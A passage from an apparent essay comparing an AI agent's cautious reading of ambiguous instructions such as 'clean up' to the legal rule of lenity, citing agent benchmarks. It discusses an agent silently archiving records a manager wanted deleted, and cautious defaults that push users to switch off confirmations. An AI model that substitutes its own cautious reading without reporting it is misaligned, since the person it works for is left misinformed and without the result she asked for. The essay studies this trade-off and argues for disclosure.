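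An agent that chooses its default by expected loss can tidy the test folder without asking and still wait before deleting the records, so it avoids most of this problem.

### Whether caution teaches users to be clearer

Defenders of lenity argue that narrow readings prompt legislatures to write clearer laws. An agent's cautious default could likewise prompt users to write clearer instructions. This would take less effort than redrafting a law, since the manager only has to write "delete" instead of "clean up". In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use. Based on their experiment, Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact object they want changed.

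These experiments don't show whether users would learn this, because the user was either simulated or absent. Users seem likely to learn it only if they find out what the agent did. A prosecutor who loses a case knows which words caused the loss. But if the agent archives the records silently, the manager may believe for months that they are gone, and she will write the same instruction next time. The agent could instead tell her that it archived the records because "clean up" might not mean deletion, and that she can write "delete" if she wants them gone.

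An agent's caution may also lead users to remove useful safeguards. A manager who is tired of cautious readings can add "delete whatever you like and don't ask me" to every instruction, turn off confirmations, or switch to a less cautious agent. Congress can respond to lenity with a broadly worded statute, but it cannot switch to a different Supreme Court. Developers who want users to keep a cautious agent therefore have to make its caution less of a burden, which is another reason for the agent to archive and report when it can, and to ask only before steps that can't be undone.
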